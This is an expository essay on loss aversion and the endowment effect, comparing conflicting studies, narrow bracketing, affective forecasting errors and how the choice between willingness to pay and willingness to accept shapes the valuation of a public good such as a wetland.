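### Why the studies disagree

Gächter and colleagues suggested that their results differed from those of Chapman and colleagues because a toy car is a good and a lottery ticket is not. Two other studies allow a test of this explanation. In *The empirical relationship between nonstandard economic behaviors*, Dean and Ortoleva (2019) measured 11 behaviours in the laboratory in 190 Brown University students and found a strong correlation between loss aversion and the endowment effect.

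In *The Endowment Effect in the General Population*, Fehr and Kübler (2022) studied the exchange of goods in a representative sample of German households. At the start of an interview, each household received either a towel or a notebook with a pen, both worth about €5. At the end, the interviewer offered to exchange it for the other item. Only 32% of about 2,800 people traded, instead of the half expected if ownership had no effect. Participants also said which hypothetical coin tosses they would accept, where each toss offered a gain of €45 or a loss of between €5 and €55. The correlation between trading and loss aversion in the coin tosses was .01.

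For comparison, suppose that half of these people had no loss aversion and traded 50% of the time. The other half would then have traded 14% of the time, and a perfect measure of loss aversion would have correlated −.39 with trading. Errors in the hypothetical answers would weaken that correlation, but probably not to zero.

| Sample | Lottery tickets | Goods |
|---|---|---|
| Students or car buyers | Strong link (Dean and Ortoleva) | Strong link (Gächter and colleagues) |
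| Representative of a country | No positive link (Chapman and colleagues) | No link (Fehr and Kübler) |

The type of item therefore doesn't explain the disagreement. Real payment doesn't explain it either, because both Gächter and colleagues and Chapman and colleagues paid people according to their choices. Only Chapman and colleagues corrected for errors, but this correction normally makes a correlation stronger, so it doesn't explain why theirs was weaker.

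Differences between the samples are a better explanation. Among the top 5% of Americans on a short reasoning test, one of the measures correlated .21 with the price gap, and among students at the University of Pittsburgh it correlated .15. Selling and buying prices were also positively correlated in both groups. Perhaps people who reason carefully apply the same preferences to different questions, while others respond more to how each question is set up. But the top-5% group had only 47 people, and the .21 and .15 come from a search through many groups and measures.

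Reasoning ability doesn't explain the result for the car buyers, whose education varied widely. Their correlation of .68 between coin tosses and toy car prices is also surprisingly high, about the same as the correlations between two versions of the same question in the American surveys (.64 to .83). A habit of refusing or differences among the twelve interviewers could have contributed. However, the German households could also refuse both the coin tosses and the exchange, and their answers showed no link. Nobody has fully explained the car buyers' result.

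The representative samples deserve more weight because they are much larger and cover two countries and two types of item. For most adults, reluctance to accept mixed gambles seems to predict the size of their endowment effect poorly. The link may be real among some students and other selected groups, which could be one reason it seemed plausible for so long.

### A separate loss aversion for goods

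Fehr and Kübler offered two explanations for their result that are consistent with loss aversion. One was that nearly everyone was loss averse, so loss aversion varied too little for them to detect a link. This is not very convincing, because their measure of loss aversion varied enough to be related to age, gender, education and income. The trading decisions also don't seem to have been random, since people who traded were more likely to own shares and to move home during the following year.

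Their other explanation was that people feel differently about losing goods than about losing money. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, provide some support for measuring loss aversion more directly. They measured each person's attitude to gains and losses, then studied how people exchanged goods and how much they worked. The attitudes varied widely, and not everyone was loss averse.

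This variation matters for the theory that people's expectations set their reference points. If so, telling owners in advance that they can trade should make loss-averse people more willing to trade, because they no longer expect to keep what they have. It should have the opposite effect on people who give gains more weight than losses. The average effect could then be zero even if the theory is correct. Campos-Mercade and colleagues found that people's responses depended on their attitudes to gains and losses, as the theory implies. Fehr and Kübler also told half of their respondents about the exchange in advance. This did not change how many traded, and loss aversion in gambles did not explain the lack of an effect.

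These results could both be correct if people have a separate λ for goods. Loss aversion could then still cause the endowment effect for towels and toy cars, but it would be a different trait from the one that makes people refuse bets. But a separate λ for goods can't explain the results for lottery tickets, because tickets pay only money. Defenders would need to assume that people have one kind of loss aversion for giving up a gamble they own and another for losing money in it.

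### Caution as a common cause

Another theory gives both behaviours a common cause without requiring them to occur in the same people. Chapman and colleagues describe Cautious Utility, a model by Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, David Dillenberger and Pietro Ortoleva in which people are unsure of their preferences and choose cautiously. As with inertia, someone who is unsure what a mug is worth will pay no more than its lowest plausible value and sell it for no less than its highest. The same person may be unsure how to weigh a possible gain against a possible loss, and so avoid mixed gambles.

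People who are unsure what a ticket is worth may still be sure how to compare gains with losses. The model therefore allows any correlation between the price gap and loss aversion, including zero. It also allows the two prices to be unrelated, if the low and high ends of people's ranges are unrelated. Because the model allows so many results, the surveys are compatible with it but are only a weak test of it. To test it, researchers would have to measure each kind of uncertainty separately. The basic version also doesn't explain the 30% of people who asked less to sell the ticket than they offered to buy it, unless some people use the most optimistic value instead of the most cautious one.

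### A loss weight that depends on the range of outcomes

Charles-Cadogan cites the lack of a link in the American surveys as one reason for the July 2026 model in which λ changes with the size of a trade. In that model, λ is the slope of the value curve for losses at the relevant loss, divided by the slope of the curve for gains at the relevant gain.

Suppose that a gain of x is worth √x and a loss of x, before weighting, is worth x^.8. At x = 1, the slopes are .5 for gains and .8 for losses, so λ, the ratio of the loss slope to the gain slope, is 1.6. A buyer will pay up to about 0.56 for one unit, the price at which 1.6 times the value of the payment as a loss equals the value of the good. A seller will want at least 2.56, because the value of the money must be 1.6 times the value of the lost unit. The paper proves that a λ above 1 leads to a price gap in this way if the scales for gains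 and losses are comparable.

The paper also proves that the gap disappears if λ approaches 1 as transactions get larger or more familiar. But it assumes that λ moves this way rather than deriving it from the value curves. With the curves above, λ would rise from 1.6 for one unit to about 6.4 for 100 units, so the paper's example of a shrinking gap uses a separate formula that moves λ toward 1. A companion paper, *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026), instead assumes that λ grows without limit as the possible gain approaches its maximum. Charles-Cadogan treats the two assumptions as belonging to separate applications, but a researcher would need to know in advance which one applies.

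These proofs show what follows from the assumptions, not that people behave this way, and the paper on prices contains no data. It also doesn't predict whether people with wider price gaps will refuse more bets. Its formula for gambles divides the value of losses by λ, whereas its formulas for prices multiply by λ, which Charles-Cadogan describes as a reporting convention.

A difference in range also probably doesn't explain the lack of a link in the American surveys. The tickets could pay 0 or 10,000 points, and one of the mixed gambles could win or lose 5,000, so the best and worst outcomes were 10,000 points apart in both. A direct test of the model would change the range of outcomes for the same people in both tasks and check whether their price gaps and willingness to bet changed as it predicts.

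## Is it irrational to treat gains and losses differently?

Weighing losses heavily in bets and lightly in trades isn't necessarily a mistake, since people's tastes can differ from one activity to another. To show that people are irrational, a critic needs a standard that doesn't depend on their tastes. Kahneman and Tversky used invariance, the principle that a preference between two options should not depend on how someone describes them. If people agree that two versions of a choice are equivalent when they see both, they should choose the same option when they see either version alone.

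The best-known violation concerns an imaginary disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked one group to choose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 72% chose to save the 200. Another group chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22% chose the certain outcome, although it was the same as saving 200. Kahneman and Tversky later reported that people were still inconsistent when they answered both versions within a few minutes. Even after rereading the problems, they wanted to choose the certain outcome in the first version and gamble in the second, while also wanting to be consistent.

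### A popular pair of choices that loses money

Tversky and Kahneman also showed that such preferences can cost money. They gave 150 people two decisions and asked them to read both before answering.

| Decision | Option | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: gain $240 for certain | 84% |
| First | B: 25% chance of gaining $1,000 | 16% |
| Second | C: lose $750 for certain | 13% |
| Second | D: 75% chance of losing $1,000 | 87% |

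The most popular combination was A and D, which 73% chose. Only 3% chose B and C. The next table adds up the outcomes.

| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | 240 + 0 = +240 | 240 − 1,000 = −760 |
| B and C | 1,000 − 750 = +250 | 0 − 750 = −750 |

B and C leave a person $10 better off than the popular pair, whether they win or lose. Choosing the popular pair therefore violates dominance, the principle that nobody should choose an option that is worse in some respect and better in none. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the two combined gambles to another 86 people, all chose B and C.

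People make this mistake with real money too. Rabin and Weizsäcker, in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, report that 60% of the people who played for small real stakes in the 1981 study chose A and D. In their own laboratory experiment, with gains and losses of up to £10, 28% did. With large imaginary amounts, about 60% did, both in the laboratory and in a representative survey of Americans. When people saw the combinations already added up, the share choosing A and D fell to zero in the laboratory and 6% in the survey. Most of the error therefore came from making each decision on its own, which Rabin and Weizsäcker call narrow bracketing. They estimate that about 89% of people do this, although the estimate assumes that everyone has the same attitude to risk.

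The trap works even if prospect theory is wrong. Option B is option D with $1,000 added to both outcomes, so the pair is another example of a translation. Rabin and Weizsäcker proved that a similar trap exists for anyone who brackets narrowly and whose attitude to a gamble changes when every outcome rises or falls by the same amount. Williams's subjects fit this description. They wanted a 65% chance of winning before they would risk 100 to win 100, so they would presumably rather lose 1 for certain than take that gamble with a 50% chance of winning. They would also presumably rather take an even chance of losing 200 or nothing than lose 99 for certain, since a 20% chance of escaping a loss was enough for them to gamble. Together, these choices lead to a loss of either 1 or 201, while the opposite choices lead to a gain of 1 or a loss of 199 with the same probabilities.

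Loss aversion alone can have the same effect. Someone with a λ of 2 and no other departure from expected value would rather lose $20 for certain than take an even chance of winning or losing $100, because the two options have values of −40 and −50. The same person would choose an even chance of winning $200 over a sure $90. Together, these choices give an even chance of winning $180 or losing $20, while the opposite choices would have given an even chance of winning $190 or losing $10.

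In each case, the person could avoid the mistake by adding up the outcomes first and still dislike losses. So the examples are stronger evidence against narrow bracketing than against loss aversion. Kahneman and Tversky noted that business schools already advised students to think in terms of total assets, but they thought this advice was easier to give than to follow. Few people can combine all the risks they face, especially when the decisions are months apart.

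### A different self at each level of wealth

Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre i Benach argue that translation effects also create a problem for judging what is good for a person. Suppose that a woman with €1,000 prefers a sure gain of €80 to an 80% chance of gaining €100, but with €1,100 she would prefer a 20% chance of losing €100 to a sure loss of €20. Both choices are between ending up with €1,080 for certain and taking a gamble with an 80% chance of leaving her with €1,100 and a 20% chance of leaving her with €1,000.

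Suppose a government must choose between two policies that would have these effects on her. Economists normally treat people as the best judges of their own welfare, so they would ask which outcome she prefers. Her poorer self prefers the certain €1,080 but her richer self prefers the gamble, so her choices don't show which policy is better for her. An official who follows one self's preference over the other's needs a reason beyond those preferences.

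Other changes in attitude to risk don't cause this conflict. Someone who gambles only when the stakes are small, or only when the bad outcome is likely, can still rank final outcomes consistently. So a person whose preferences reverse when gains become losses may still have a single self, as long as the reversal comes entirely from the change in probabilities.

An official could get the other answer from the woman by giving her €100 first and then asking what she would like to do with it, so the government can't resolve the conflict just by following the preferences she has now, with €1,000. The argument is sound for anyone who has such preferences, though it may not apply to most people. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre i Benach inferred the effect from separate groups of 21 students and assumed that the same people would behave similarly if they were richer. If the two groups were alike, their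 answers imply that the conflict affects between 18% and 33% of choices, averaged over the seven amounts.

### Whether losses feel as bad as people expect

The main defense of loss aversion is that a loss may really hurt more than an equal gain pleases. If so, a person who turns down an even bet avoids more pain than they give up in pleasure. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that people "should be entitled to their own values", even though they thought some consequences of those values were unacceptable.

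The defense also applies to some violations of invariance. In one study cited by Kahneman and Tversky, 80% of people preferred a 25% chance of losing $200 to a sure loss of $50, but only 35% refused to pay $50 for insurance against the same risk. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that people treat an insurance premium as the cost of protection, which hurts less than a plain loss. If the word "insurance" makes the payment less painful, the two choices lead to different experiences, and people can reasonably choose differently. The defense doesn't apply when the wording affects only the decision. Patients and doctors choose differently between lung cancer treatments when they read about death rates instead of survival rates, but the wording is unlikely to affect what the patient later goes through.

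The defense therefore depends on how losses feel when they happen. In two studies reported in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, people predicted that losing a gamble would affect them more than winning the same amount. When they gambled, their losses affected them less than they had predicted. They had overestimated how much they would dwell on a loss and underestimated how easily they would explain it away.

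*Financial Loss Aversion Illusion* (Merkle, 2019) found a similar difference among UK investors between 2008 and 2010, when large gains and losses were common. Their λ was about 2.2 for the returns they expected and about 1.2 for the returns they had experienced. This difference changes the value of a bet with an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. With a λ of 2.2, the bet is worth 75 − 110 = −35, and the investor refuses it. With a λ of 1.2, it is worth 75 − 60 = +15, so the refusal was a mistake judged by the investor's own later feelings.

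According to Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018), even professional traders are loss averse, and experience reduces loss aversion without eliminating it. That would make sense if people learned to better predict how losses would feel but kept some real dislike of them. Mellers and Yin (2023), in *Reference Point Theory*, offer some evidence for the defense of treating gains and losses differently. In three studies, people's feelings about reference points, options and outcomes predicted their risky choices. But people can follow their feelings when they choose and still be wrong about how they will feel later.

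Merkle nevertheless regards loss aversion as a legitimate part of preferences. This is reasonable, because a λ of 1.2 is still above 1 and because feelings after the event are not the only ones that matter. Someone who would lie awake worrying about a bet has a good reason to refuse it, even if losing would turn out to be bearable. The evidence suggests that some loss aversion is a taste, but that a large part of it, at least for money, comes from mispredicting how losses will feel.

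### Small sums and new possessions

The defense is weakest for small amounts. Suppose someone with a λ of 2 gets 50 chances a year to bet on a coin toss that wins $15 or loses $10. They value each bet at 7.50 − 10 = −2.50, so they refuse them all. Taking all 50 would earn $125 on average, with about a 6% chance of losing money over the year. The refusals make sense as a taste only if each $10 loss would hurt separately and as much as the person expects. Most people would probably forget a $10 loss within days, and they could make it hurt less by looking only at the yearly total.

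It is harder to judge someone who refuses to part with a mug after owning it for a few minutes. At the University of British Columbia, the median seller wanted $7.00 for a mug, while the median chooser valued it at $3.50. A typical seller would therefore turn down $5 for the mug, but as a chooser would have taken the $5 instead of the mug. Selling might cause a moment of regret, but it would leave the seller in the same position as a chooser who had taken the money.

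Kahneman and Tversky describe twins with identical tastes who find two places equally attractive. After the twins settle in different places, neither wants to move, because each now notices what the other place lacks. If either twin did move, the new place would presumably become the reference point in time, and that twin would want to stay there. The pain of a loss therefore comes partly from changing one's situation, and it may be brief. Avoiding it could be worth giving up a small, short-lived benefit, but it is a poor reason to turn down a much better job or home. This reasoning does not apply to a loss that people never get used to, and we can learn little about such losses from experiments with new mugs.

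### Three ways to look for mistakes

Economists would like to identify mistakes without having to measure feelings. Bernheim and colleagues call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information, the person's own goals and perfect skill in pursuing them would choose differently. They compared three methods of finding such choices:

- **Checking understanding.** People fill in the probability and payment for each possible outcome. A choice is suspect if they get any of these wrong.
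- **Asking about confidence.** People rate their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. A choice is suspect if the rating is low, which in the table means below 50.
- **Matching patterns.** People make similar choices that involve no risk, so one answer is objectively better. If they make the same kind of error there, their behavior with real gambles is suspect. Oprea used this method with his mirrors.

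The table shows how often people chose a sure amount over a gamble. Someone who went by expected value would have chosen the sure amount 50% of the time.

| Method | Suspect choices | Other choices | What the method implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking understanding | 67% | 75% | Caution is not a result of misunderstanding |
| Asking about confidence | 43% | 78% | Taking risks looks more like a mistake than caution does |
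| Matching patterns | 64% (riskless versions) | 76% (real gambles) | Much of the caution is a mistake |

The last two methods give conflicting results because neither reliably measures mistakes. In a further experiment, Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they had been less than fully confident in some of their choices between gambles and sure amounts. For half of these choices, a top reason was that the option they picked was risky. Reasons suggesting a possible mistake, such as having used a mental shortcut, came top for only 22%. People may be quite sure that they want to gamble even though they don't know whether they will win. Pattern matching is unreliable because many people mistook the riskless versions for real gambles, the same weakness that critics found in Oprea's experiment.

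Checking whether people understood their options is the most reliable of the three, but passing the check doesn't prove that a choice was good. In the riskless choices, about a quarter of people's objective errors came after they had described both options correctly.

None of this research directly settles whether loss aversion is a mistake, because the gambles involved only gains. However, Bernheim and colleagues doubt that any evidence could prove that someone who fully understood the options and their consequences should have wanted something else. On this view, loss aversion couldn't be called a mistake if people knew how a loss would feel. People who predict that feeling wrongly misunderstand a consequence of their choice, and a table of probabilities and payments can't reveal this error. Bernheim and colleagues acknowledge that expected disappointment is hard to measure. Comparing people's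 predictions with their later feelings is probably a better way to test whether loss aversion is a mistake than any of the three methods.

### Putting a price on damage to a public good

Governments sometimes have to set policy before researchers agree on whether loss aversion is a taste or a mistake, but the best policy doesn't always depend on the answer. Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, studied German workers, many of whom retire exactly at the official "normal" age. In a simple model of loss aversion, raising that age makes workers better off either way. If loss aversion is a mistake, they have been retiring too early, and a higher normal age corrects this. If it is a taste, a higher normal age makes retiring at any given age feel less like a loss of leisure. The answer does matter for whether to offer larger pensions to people who work longer,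 because a generous bonus can correct a mistake but will distort a sensible choice.

Reck and Seibold point out that their results, taken at face value, would justify setting the normal retirement age as high as possible. They give several reasons not to, including that workers might stop believing in an unrealistic age. Still, the implication is a reason to be wary of counting every felt loss as a loss of welfare, because a government could then claim to help people merely by lowering their expectations.

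The answer matters more when a government has to value damage to something people share. Suppose that a development worth $7 million would destroy a wetland used by 100,000 households. The average household would pay $40 to save the wetland but would want 2.6 times as much, $104, to accept its destruction (2.6 is the median ratio in Horowitz and McConnell's survey). The development should go ahead if the government measures the damage by willingness to pay (WTP), which totals $4 million, but not if it uses willingness to accept (WTA), which totals $10.4 million.

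In the standard economic account, the right measure depends on who has the right to decide what happens to the wetland. If the developer is entitled to build, the households would have to pay for protection, and WTP measures what it is worth to them. If the households are entitled to the wetland, the developer should have to compensate them, and WTA measures how much compensation they would need. But the survey answers may not reflect the real harm. The next table assumes that the households have the right to the wetland and uses Merkle's λ of 1.2 for how bad losses feel when they actually happen.

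| Why households ask for more than they would pay | Damage per household | Total damage | Should the development go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else can replace the wetland | $104 | $10.4 million | No |
| Its loss would feel as bad as they expect | $104 | $10.4 million | No |
| They exaggerate when asked for a selling price | $40 | $4.0 million | Yes |
| They overestimate the pain of losing the wetland, and don't feel payments as losses | $48 | $4.8 million | Yes |
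| They overestimate the pain of losing both the wetland and money | $77 | $7.7 million | No |

The last row shows that WTP is not a neutral measure either. If households feel a payment as a loss, a λ of about 1.61 produces the ratio of 2.6, because it both raises the selling price and lowers the buying price. The wetland is then worth about $64.50 to them as a gain, and losing it would do them $77 of harm. An official who chose WTP to avoid loss aversion would undervalue the wetland by almost half.

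Merkle's figure comes from investment returns, and people may find the permanent loss of a place they know harder to explain away than a financial loss. But children born after the wetland has gone would not feel its absence as a loss, so present households' WTA could overstate the harm to those children. The reference point can also be unclear. If a farmer drained a wetland 30 years ago, restoring it may be a gain for new residents but the recovery of a loss for long-time residents.

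WTA is easiest to defend when people have a right to something that they can't replace and would miss for years. Using WTP would let a developer destroy the wetland for less than it would take to compensate the people who lost it. The case for WTA is much weaker for a small park with a similar one nearby. A high selling price there is more likely to reflect a bad prediction or an objection to the question, so an official would have good reason to give more weight to WTP.
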